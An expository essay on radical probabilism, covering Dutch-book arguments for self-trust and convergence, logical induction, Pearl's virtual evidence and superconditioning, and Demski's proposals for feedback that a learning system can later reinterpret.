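Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.7 in X but expects its credence tomorrow to average 0.6. A bookie sells the agent a ticket for $0.70 that pays $1 if X is true. The bookie also pays the agent $0.60 for a promise to hand over, tomorrow, a dollar amount equal to the agent's new credence in X. Tomorrow the bookie collects that amount and spends exactly that much buying back the ticket, for a profit of $0.10 whatever the new credence is. Unlike the Dutch book for conditioning, this one doesn't require the bookie to know how the agent will update, only the prices the agent offers today.

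Skyrms obtains the same result without assuming any model of belief change, requiring only that today's prices be some weighted average of tomorrow's possible prices. This requirement applies to any market. If an orange costs three times as much as an apple today, and will cost no more than an apple tomorrow, a trader can make money by selling oranges now for delivery tomorrow. Skyrms points out that Jeffrey's rule alone does not guarantee this coherence, because an agent could keep all its conditional credences fixed and still expect to be more confident of p tomorrow than it is today.

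Demski also proposes that updates should match conditioning on average. If an agent will definitely learn whether E is true, its expected future credence in H, given E, should equal its current credence in H conditional on E. The agent whose credence in B might move to either 0.6 or 1.0 on learning A satisfies this principle if it thinks the two equally likely, because they average 0.8, its current credence in B conditional on A. Demski does not prove the principle and says it may need further conditions.

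Self-trust is a stronger constraint, from which the one about expected credence follows:

Pₙ(X | Pₘ(X) = y) = y

In words, if the agent learned what its future credence would be, it would adopt that credence now. Skyrms proves this with two tickets. One pays $1 if tomorrow's credence in X is y, and the other pays $1 if tomorrow's credence is y and X is also true. If tomorrow's credence is something else, both tickets will be worthless. If it is y, the first will be worth $1 and the second will be worth y dollars. The second must therefore cost y times as much as the first today, and the ratio of their prices is today's credence in X conditional on tomorrow's credence being y. Skyrms concludes that a coherent agent does update by conditioning, but on propositions about its own future credences. Such propositions are very different from the reports of experience that C. I. Lewis thought must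 be certain, and they don't help the agent work out what to believe.

The proof assumes that the truth of every claim is eventually revealed and that somebody settles every bet. Even then, exact self-trust is too strong for an agent that can have credences about its own credences. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks about the claim "you will give this claim a credence below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow". If you learned that your credence would be exactly 80%, you could infer that the claim was false, so your conditional credence should be 0, not the 0.8 that exact self-trust requires. They replace exact self-trust with an approximate version, in which a reasoner that learned its later credence would be above some threshold would now have a credence at least about that high. They blur the threshold slightly so that paradoxical claims can't be used to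 exploit it.

Demski thinks an agent should not trust every belief it might come to hold. Someone who expects to reach better conclusions by thinking should not expect the same from a psychedelic pill that rewrites their beliefs. When a reader asked how this follows from the axioms, Demski conceded that it doesn't, and called it the sensible interpretation of them. The formula for self-trust does not specify which future states count as the agent's own, and Demski thinks people often cannot say what distinguishes a continuation of their thinking from a disruption of it.

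### Convergence and calibration

Demski also requires that an agent's credence in each proposition eventually settle. If the credence keeps falling below one level and rising above a higher one, a bookie can profit repeatedly by buying tickets from the agent when they are cheap and selling them back when they are expensive.

He argues that conditioning can violate this requirement. Suppose an agent is sure that a coin lands heads with probability either 1/3 or 2/3, and thinks the two equally likely, but the coin is fair. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each tail halves them, so the odds are always 2 to the power of heads minus tails. With a fair coin, the difference between heads and tails returns to zero infinitely often, and each time the agent gives both hypotheses probability 1/2 again. The difference also reaches +10 and −10 infinitely often, so the agent keeps becoming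 more than 99.9% sure of one false hypothesis and then the other. Demski thinks that a rational agent would notice the pattern and stay close to 1/2.

The Bayesian can reply that the agent gave no credence to a fair coin. If either of its hypotheses were true, heads or tails would pull steadily ahead and its credences would converge, so its prior assigns probability 1 to convergence. The bookie's scheme also looks fair to this agent. According to its credences, someone who buys a ticket on the 2/3 hypothesis at $0.33 has an even chance of selling it later at $0.67 and an even chance of seeing its price fall towards zero.

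Demski answers, through Jeffrey in the dialogue, that the real world is too big to be among any agent's hypotheses. For instance, two ideal reasoners playing rock-paper-scissors cannot both predict each other perfectly. The Bayesian then says that an agent with a good prior will at least converge on the best of its hypotheses. That works for any coin with a fixed bias if the prior covers every bias. But suppose the coin lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, and so on. The overall proportion of heads keeps swinging between about 1/6 and 5/6, so the agent keeps switching between being nearly sure that the coin favours heads and nearly sure that it favours tails. The Bayesian can add hypotheses about such runs, but the critic can then invent another sequence, and Demski says he doesn't know who would win.

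Calibration raises a similar dispute. An agent is calibrated if about 80% of the propositions to which it gives a credence of 0.8 are true, and likewise for other credences. If 90% of the propositions at 0.8 are true, a bookie can buy tickets on them from the agent for $0.85 each, when the agent values them at $0.80, and make an average of five cents per ticket. Demski thinks that a rational agent should eventually notice this and raise those credences, even if none of its hypotheses explains the error.

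Neither bookie is guaranteed a profit. The one betting against an oscillating agent may buy a ticket just before the price falls for good, and the one betting against a miscalibrated agent may have a run of bad luck. Demski acknowledges this about calibration in the essay. When a reader asked which bookies count, he conceded the same about convergence, and that his argument for convergence fails as he gave it if a Dutch book must guarantee a profit. He said that other proofs existed, though he had not studied their details, and referred readers to Zabell's *It All Adds Up* (2002).

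Skyrms sketches how such a proof goes. If an agent's current credence always equals its expected future credence, its credences form a martingale. A standard theorem implies that they converge, provided the agent's probabilities are additive over infinitely many propositions. Skyrms credits Zabell with a version that requires only finitely many bets at a time.

But the theorem shows only that a coherent agent gives probability 1 to its own convergence. The agent with the two false hypotheses about the coin does that too. The result supports convergence as a constraint on radical probabilists, but it doesn't support Demski's claim that they have a guarantee conditioning lacks.

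### Algorithms and logical induction

Demski's critic also objects that any rule for changing credences is predictable to somebody who knows the rule. If predictable updates must be rigid, an agent that follows an algorithm seems to have no fluid updates left, so the objection seems especially strong for machines. Demski replies that updates must be rigid only if the agent itself can predict them. An algorithm can determine every future credence even if the agent has no quicker way to find out those credences than to run it.

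Logical induction makes this reply precise. Garrabrant and colleagues treat credences as prices in a market. Each day, an algorithm sets a price for every sentence in a formal language, and a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true. A slow deductive process keeps proving theorems. Traders see the prices and buy or sell shares. Each trader must be efficiently computable, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

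A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits. A trader exploits a market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains do not, counting every value of its holdings that is compatible with the theorems published so far. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at $0.50 forever and a trader buys one share a day. Until a proof appears, the trader risks only what it has paid. Afterwards, it gains another $0.50 every day without limit. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. If it is provable that at least one of two sentences is true, and their shares cost $0.20 and $0.30, a trader can buy one of each for $0.50 and hold a pair worth at least $1.

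To build a logical inductor, the algorithm has to find prices that leave a trader with no profitable trade, even though the trader's orders depend on the prices. By definition, a trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, so a trader who would buy at a low price and sell at a high one must do neither at some price in between. Fletcher (2017), in *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor*, describes how Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to many prices at once. The theorem is applied to a procedure that raises the price of whatever the trader wants to buy and lowers the price of whatever it wants to sell. It guarantees that the procedure leaves some set of prices unchanged, and the trader cannot profit at those prices. As the days pass, the algorithm combines more and more traders into a single large one and sets prices that leave this combined trader with no profitable trade.

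The algorithm is fixed, so a bookie with enough computing power could calculate tomorrow's prices today and make money. Such a bookie is outside the permitted class, as is a bookie in an ordinary Dutch book who has already seen the coin land. If an efficient trader could foresee a rise, it would buy beforehand, and the algorithm would already have to set a higher price. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's current expectations approach its expected future expectations, which is an approximate form of Demski's first constraint. The inductor also learns patterns long before it can prove them. If a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the inductor eventually assigns a high probability to this for each new input, without running the program. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after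 checking enough of them.

Convergence and calibration now follow, because a trader no longer needs a guaranteed profit. A trader that buys low and sells high may end up with one worthless ticket, but its gains are unlimited if the price keeps oscillating. Among sentences priced near 80%, the proportion that are true approaches 80% if it converges. It may not converge if the sentences come in ever larger groups that are all true or all false, and even a good reasoner could then look badly calibrated for long periods.

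This gives Demski the guarantees he wants, but only by changing the test of rationality. The Bayesian with the two coin hypotheses fails the new test because its credences oscillate if the coin is fair. It can still object that it is certain the coin is not fair, and that a possible loss in a world it has ruled out is no reason to change its mind. Accepting Demski's answer means judging an agent partly by how it would do in worlds it considers impossible. That standard is reasonable for agents whose hypotheses are sure to leave something out, which includes every agent anyone could build, but the old Dutch book argument does not establish it.

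The test is also very lenient over any finite period. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days, so an agent could hold absurd credences for a million days and still pass. They describe their algorithm as impractical, and most of its guarantees hold only in the limit, with no useful bound on when they take effect.

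## Virtual evidence in Demski's account, and whether it is still Bayesian

An agent cannot state in advance how it will make a fluid update, so such updates are hard to describe or pass on to others. Demski uses Pearl's virtual evidence to give them a common form. He also recommends this method to people who want to combine their opinions without fully explaining how they reached them.

### A form that fits any update

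If each member of the partition is a single world, meaning a possibility that settles every question the agent can ask, Jeffrey's rule permits any change that doesn't raise a credence from zero. Dividing each world's new credence by its old one gives a λ for that world, and these λs express the same change as virtual evidence.

Suppose a juror sees three possibilities: the main witness is truthful and the defendant is guilty, the witness is lying and the defendant is guilty, or the witness is lying and the defendant is innocent. Overnight, the juror hears nothing new but goes over the timeline again and realises that it fits the witness's story and that hardly anyone else could have committed the crime.

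| World | Credence before | Credence after | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful witness, guilty defendant | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| Lying witness, guilty defendant | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Lying witness, innocent defendant | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

In whole numbers the ratios are 10:4:1, and the credence in guilt rises from 0.60 to 0.90. Conditional on the witness lying, it rises from 0.50 to 0.80, so the update is not rigid on the partition "truthful or lying". An update is rigid on a partition exactly when λ is the same for all the worlds within each member. The three values differ here, so the update is not rigid on any partition that puts two of these worlds in the same member.

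If the juror had woken up with credences of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, the ratios would have been 2:1:8 and the form would have fitted just as well. Because the form fits every update, it gives no reason to prefer one over another. In Pearl's alarm example, the householder judged the ratio first and used it to calculate a new credence, but here nobody can work out the ratios until the juror has reached the new credences. Demski concedes that there might be no point in seeing updates this way, although he also says that every update is Bayesian "with the right virtual evidence". Any limits on what the juror may come to believe have to come from Demski's other constraints, such as the one on expected future credence.

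### Combining expert opinions

Virtual evidence is more useful when somebody can judge the ratios before knowing the answer. Demski imagines that the owner of an ancient artefact wonders whether aliens made it and consults two friends. One, a metallurgist, tests the artefact and reports that the results had an 80% chance if the metal is from Earth and a 20% chance if it is not. Demski assumes that humans would always use metal from Earth and aliens never would. The other friend, an anthropologist, studies the art and writing and favours aliens by two to one.

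The ratios for human against alien origin are 4:1 and 1:2, which multiply to 2:1. If the owner started with odds of 3:1 in favour of human origin, the new odds are 6:1, and the probability rises from 75% to about 86%.

This works only if each friend reports the strength of the evidence and leaves out any prior opinion. Suppose the anthropologist also started at 3:1 in favour of humans, and ended at 1:2 after studying the style. The style would then have contributed a ratio of 1:6, and the owner's final odds should be 2:1 instead of 6:1. The two pieces of evidence must also be independent given the artefact's origin. Demski finds this condition somewhat unclear, because virtual evidence has no probability of its own to use in the usual definition. But he agrees with Pearl that people can often judge it in practice. Metal and artistic style seem unrelated, but both friends are interested in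 ancient aliens, so they could share a bias.

Demski advises people to exchange likelihoods in ordinary conversation too, because listeners can't tell from a probability alone how far to adjust their own. Suppose two colleagues both start with even odds on a claim and both end up 75% sure. If they relied on independent evidence, each has a likelihood ratio of 3:1, and together they should have odds of 9:1, or 90%. If the second was persuaded only by the first one's argument, they should both stay near 75%. The second colleague's agreement then adds evidence only if they checked the argument and would probably have noticed a mistake. Demski thinks it would be better still to exchange whole models of the question, but this would often take too long in conversation, and a group of forecasters may not be able to build one model that combines all their information.

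### Can an orthodox Bayesian use it?

Demski argues that orthodox Bayesians cannot adopt virtual evidence without giving up some of their foundations. The ratio formula defines P(H|e) only if e belongs to the event space, and virtual evidence does not. Someone who uses it treats P(H|e) as convenient notation and Bayes' theorem as the basic rule, although Bayesians normally derive the theorem from the ratio formula. The user also invents new evidence at will and never assigns a credence to a conjunction such as "the cloth is green and e", and the standard axioms don't allow either practice.

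Readers of the essay replied that the evidence could go into the event space. The householder can treat the neighbour's phone call as an event and condition on it, with the same result as Pearl's method. The householder must assign the call one probability if the alarm sounded and another if it didn't, but any two values in the right ratio will do. If the neighbour says she is 99% sure that the alarm sounded, the householder can condition on the fact that she said so. The ratio then depends on how reliable the householder thinks she is, and might be only 5:1. Another reader observed that E. T. Jaynes, an orthodox Bayesian, treated every probability as conditional on background information. Taking conditional probability as basic therefore doesn't by itself depart from orthodoxy.

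A theorem that Diaconis and Zabell published in 1982 shows exactly when this kind of reply is available. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, explains it and extends it. The question is whether some larger event space contains a proposition E such that conditioning on E turns the old credences into the new ones. It does if and only if there is a number B for which, in every world w,

P′(w) ≤ B × P(w)

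With finitely many worlds, this means only that no credence rises from zero. A rise from zero is also the exception to Demski's representation. For the juror, the smallest possible B is 2.5. Dividing each λ by 2.5 gives E probabilities of 1, 0.4 and 0.1 in the three worlds, and an overall probability of 0.40. Conditioning on E gives the juror's new credences of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10.

With infinitely many worlds, the bound rules out some updates. Suppose an agent is unsure which positive whole number n answers some question, and its credence in each n changes from 2/3ⁿ to 1/2ⁿ. No credence rises from zero, but λ is (3/2)ⁿ/2, which grows without limit. Multiplying by these λs still gives the new credences, but no proposition E could have probabilities, conditional on each n, in those ratios, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Pearl's arithmetic can therefore express some updates that are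 not conditioning in any event space, however large.

Huttegger also considers an agent that might end up with any of several sets of credences. One larger space can represent all these updates, with a partition that contains one proposition for each, if and only if the old credences are a weighted average of the new ones. If E turns out false, for example, the juror's credences become 0, 0.40 and 0.60. Weighting these by 0.6 and the other set by 0.4 gives the original 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40. A juror who would become more confident of guilt whatever happened overnight would fail this condition. The condition closely resembles Demski's constraint on expected credence, but it does not require the agent to have opinions about its own future opinions.

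Passing the test does little to show that the agent learned anything. Huttegger treats passing it as a necessary condition for rational learning and accepts that the added propositions "might be mere mathematical artifacts". Someone could be certain of a claim on Monday and certain on Tuesday that it is false, and each state could come from conditioning Sunday's credences on a different proposition.

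Reinterpreting a whole learning rule is also harder than reinterpreting a single update. *Euclidean Properties of Bayesian Updating* (Chauvin 2021) gives axioms for when relabelling an agent's belief states can turn its learning rule into a Bayesian one. Two of them require that the same input never takes different belief states to the same state, and that the order of inputs makes no difference. If "set the credence in this proposition to 0.6" counts as an input, Jeffrey's rule violates both.

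Demski accepts that one could add an event such as "an update with these ratios occurred". He objects that this adjusts the formalism to fit an update the agent made by other means, whereas orthodox Bayesians are supposed to calculate the update with Bayes' theorem.

He bases this complaint mainly on logical induction, where nothing like the neighbour's call exists beforehand. The algorithm sets its prices at a fixed point, where the pressures from all its traders balance. It cannot condition on the pressures, because they may have more than one fixed point and so do not determine the new prices. Conditioning on the fixed point would work, but the fixed point is already the new set of credences, so the likelihoods exist only once the calculation is over.

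Demski added that he used examples such as the phone call only as illustrations. The reader who had proposed conditioning on the call then agreed that logical induction is different and limited the criticism to Demski's other examples.

The readers seem right about the cases for which Pearl designed the method. An orthodox Bayesian can handle a phone call or an expert's report by enlarging the event space, so Demski's claim that virtual evidence is off limits to orthodox Bayesians is too strong. He is more convincing when he says that conditioning does not explain how a logical inductor arrives at its credences. But this is a fact about one algorithm, and some other treatment of logical uncertainty might still be fully Bayesian. The critic in Demski's dialogue still hopes for such a treatment but admits that he cannot supply one.

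They also disagree partly about the word "Bayesian". Demski considers radical probabilism Bayesian in the most important sense, because he thinks the core of Bayesianism is treating probabilities as subjective credences. He offers Bayesians two ways to accommodate virtual evidence. They can keep the ratio formula and the standard axioms but stop requiring every update to be conditioning, or they can give up the formula and the axioms and keep Bayes' theorem as the universal rule for updating. He is happy with either, and finds the first more fundamental and the second more practical. *The Value of Uncertain Evidence* gives a philosophical reason to keep the event space small. It proposes extending a theorem about the value of evidence in a way that keeps the evidence uncertain and specifies it by likelihood ratios, without adding propositions about the agent's later credences.

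### Agents inside the world they model

Enlarging the event space is less attractive for an embedded agent, which is part of the world it models. The model has to fit inside the agent, so the agent's hypotheses don't include the true world, and a Bayesian who relies on having the truth among them loses the usual learning guarantees. The reader who had defended conditioning on the phone call found this argument convincing.

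Another reader suggested adding the hypothesis "my assumptions are wrong". Suppose the coin whose runs grow fivefold this time lands one head, then 5 tails, then 25 heads. In these 31 flips, 24 of the 25 heads that had a successor were followed by another head, and 4 of the 5 tails by another tail. An agent that had assumed independent flips should now be suspicious. But to condition on these results, it needs to know how probable they are if its assumptions are wrong in some way it hasn't thought of, and the reader admitted having no principled way to find that probability. The agent could judge a likelihood ratio and enter it as virtual evidence, but the likelihood would then come from something other than its model. Demski called the suggestion a useful supplement to Bayesian updating that does not capture radical probabilism in general.

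An embedded agent also has no obvious line between its sensors and its reasoning. One reader proposed that a Bayesian could condition on the fact that the reasoning system received a certain message, and include in the model all the ways the message could be wrong. Demski objected that the model must then describe the noise in every channel. The reader thought the extra work was only a matter of degree, and added that there must be a boundary somewhere around the machinery that performs the update. Demski replied that he liked Jeffrey's idea of doing without the boundary, but had not seen Jeffrey show how.

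In a continuation of the imagined dialogue, the critic argues this point in engineering terms. The critic says a camera produces virtual evidence only if somebody builds it to, and in that case the camera is the boundary. Faults inside the reasoning system should be handled with redundant hardware. The critic would also prefer that a system reason explicitly about what its observations mean, rather than receive likelihood ratios with no model behind them.

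Demski has Jeffrey concede that some boundary remains, but Jeffrey argues that the system need not represent it as a special class of sensory propositions, because logical uncertainty blurs the distinction between observing something and working it out. A programmer or teacher could then give the system virtual evidence about any proposition, including abstract ones about how to think. The critic grants that this could be a useful way to train a system, but still suspects that a fully Bayesian method could do the same.

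### Feedback that a learner can reinterpret

Demski pursued the problem of teaching such a system in *Pointing at Normativity*, a sequence of posts that begins with "Learning Normativity" (2020). By normativity he means the kind of correctness people refer to when they say "should". His main example is language, which children learn to use correctly even though the adults around them make mistakes and nobody can state all the rules. A machine that learned this way could not treat any one source of feedback as certain, and it would have to be able to revise its interpretation of earlier feedback.

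Virtual evidence lets a learner account for uncertain evidence but not reinterpret it later. Once the learner has multiplied its odds by 4:1, the ratio stays in its credences even if it discovers that the teacher misunderstood the question. The critic's approach has an advantage here, because a learner that conditions on the teacher's message can reinterpret the message, provided its model allowed for that misunderstanding.

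Another difficulty arises when the teacher comments on the learner's hypotheses. Suppose a learner has four equally probable hypotheses, and two of them are bad in the same way. If the teacher rules out one of these, the other's probability rises from 1/4 to 1/3, because the remaining probabilities must add up to 1. Demski wants the learner to lower the probability of similar hypotheses instead, which requires it to have beliefs about what makes a hypothesis bad. He sketched a system that could accept feedback at many levels, but acknowledged that it converted each piece of feedback into a permanent update, so the learner could not reinterpret the feedback later.

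Demski later returned to the market from logical induction in *Complete Feedback*, where he proposes that a trainer should be able to insert any trader into the market. With partial feedback, the trainer can comment on only some propositions, such as rewards and sensory data. Demski argues that this always leaves undesirable hypotheses that the trainer cannot rule out. He thinks some form of complete feedback is necessary but not sufficient to solve this problem.

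In the last post of the sequence, published in 2025, Demski argued that evidence and predictions are the same kind of thing. In an ordinary betting market, a judge settles each bet. Demski replaces the judge with a trader who has unlimited money and pays $1 for every share in a true proposition. Weaker evidence comes from a trader who pushes the price only part of the way to $1, or who has less to spend. These two cases roughly correspond to Jeffrey's and Pearl's rules for uncertain evidence. A trader who holds the price at $0.60 whatever it costs fixes where the price ends up, as Jeffrey's rule does for a probability. A trader with a limited budget moves the price to a point that depends on where it started, as with Pearl's ratios.

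A trader with a limited budget can also lose it, so feedback in this form would remain open to correction, as Demski had wanted in 2020. His example is a philosophical intuition, which counts for or against a theory but can be overridden by stronger evidence or other intuitions. Unlimited budgets are riskier, because two traders with unlimited budgets could disagree about a price and neither would ever have to give way. Demski thinks an unlimited budget is safe for a trader that cannot be exploited, in a weaker sense than the one used for logical induction, but he has not yet defined that sense precisely.
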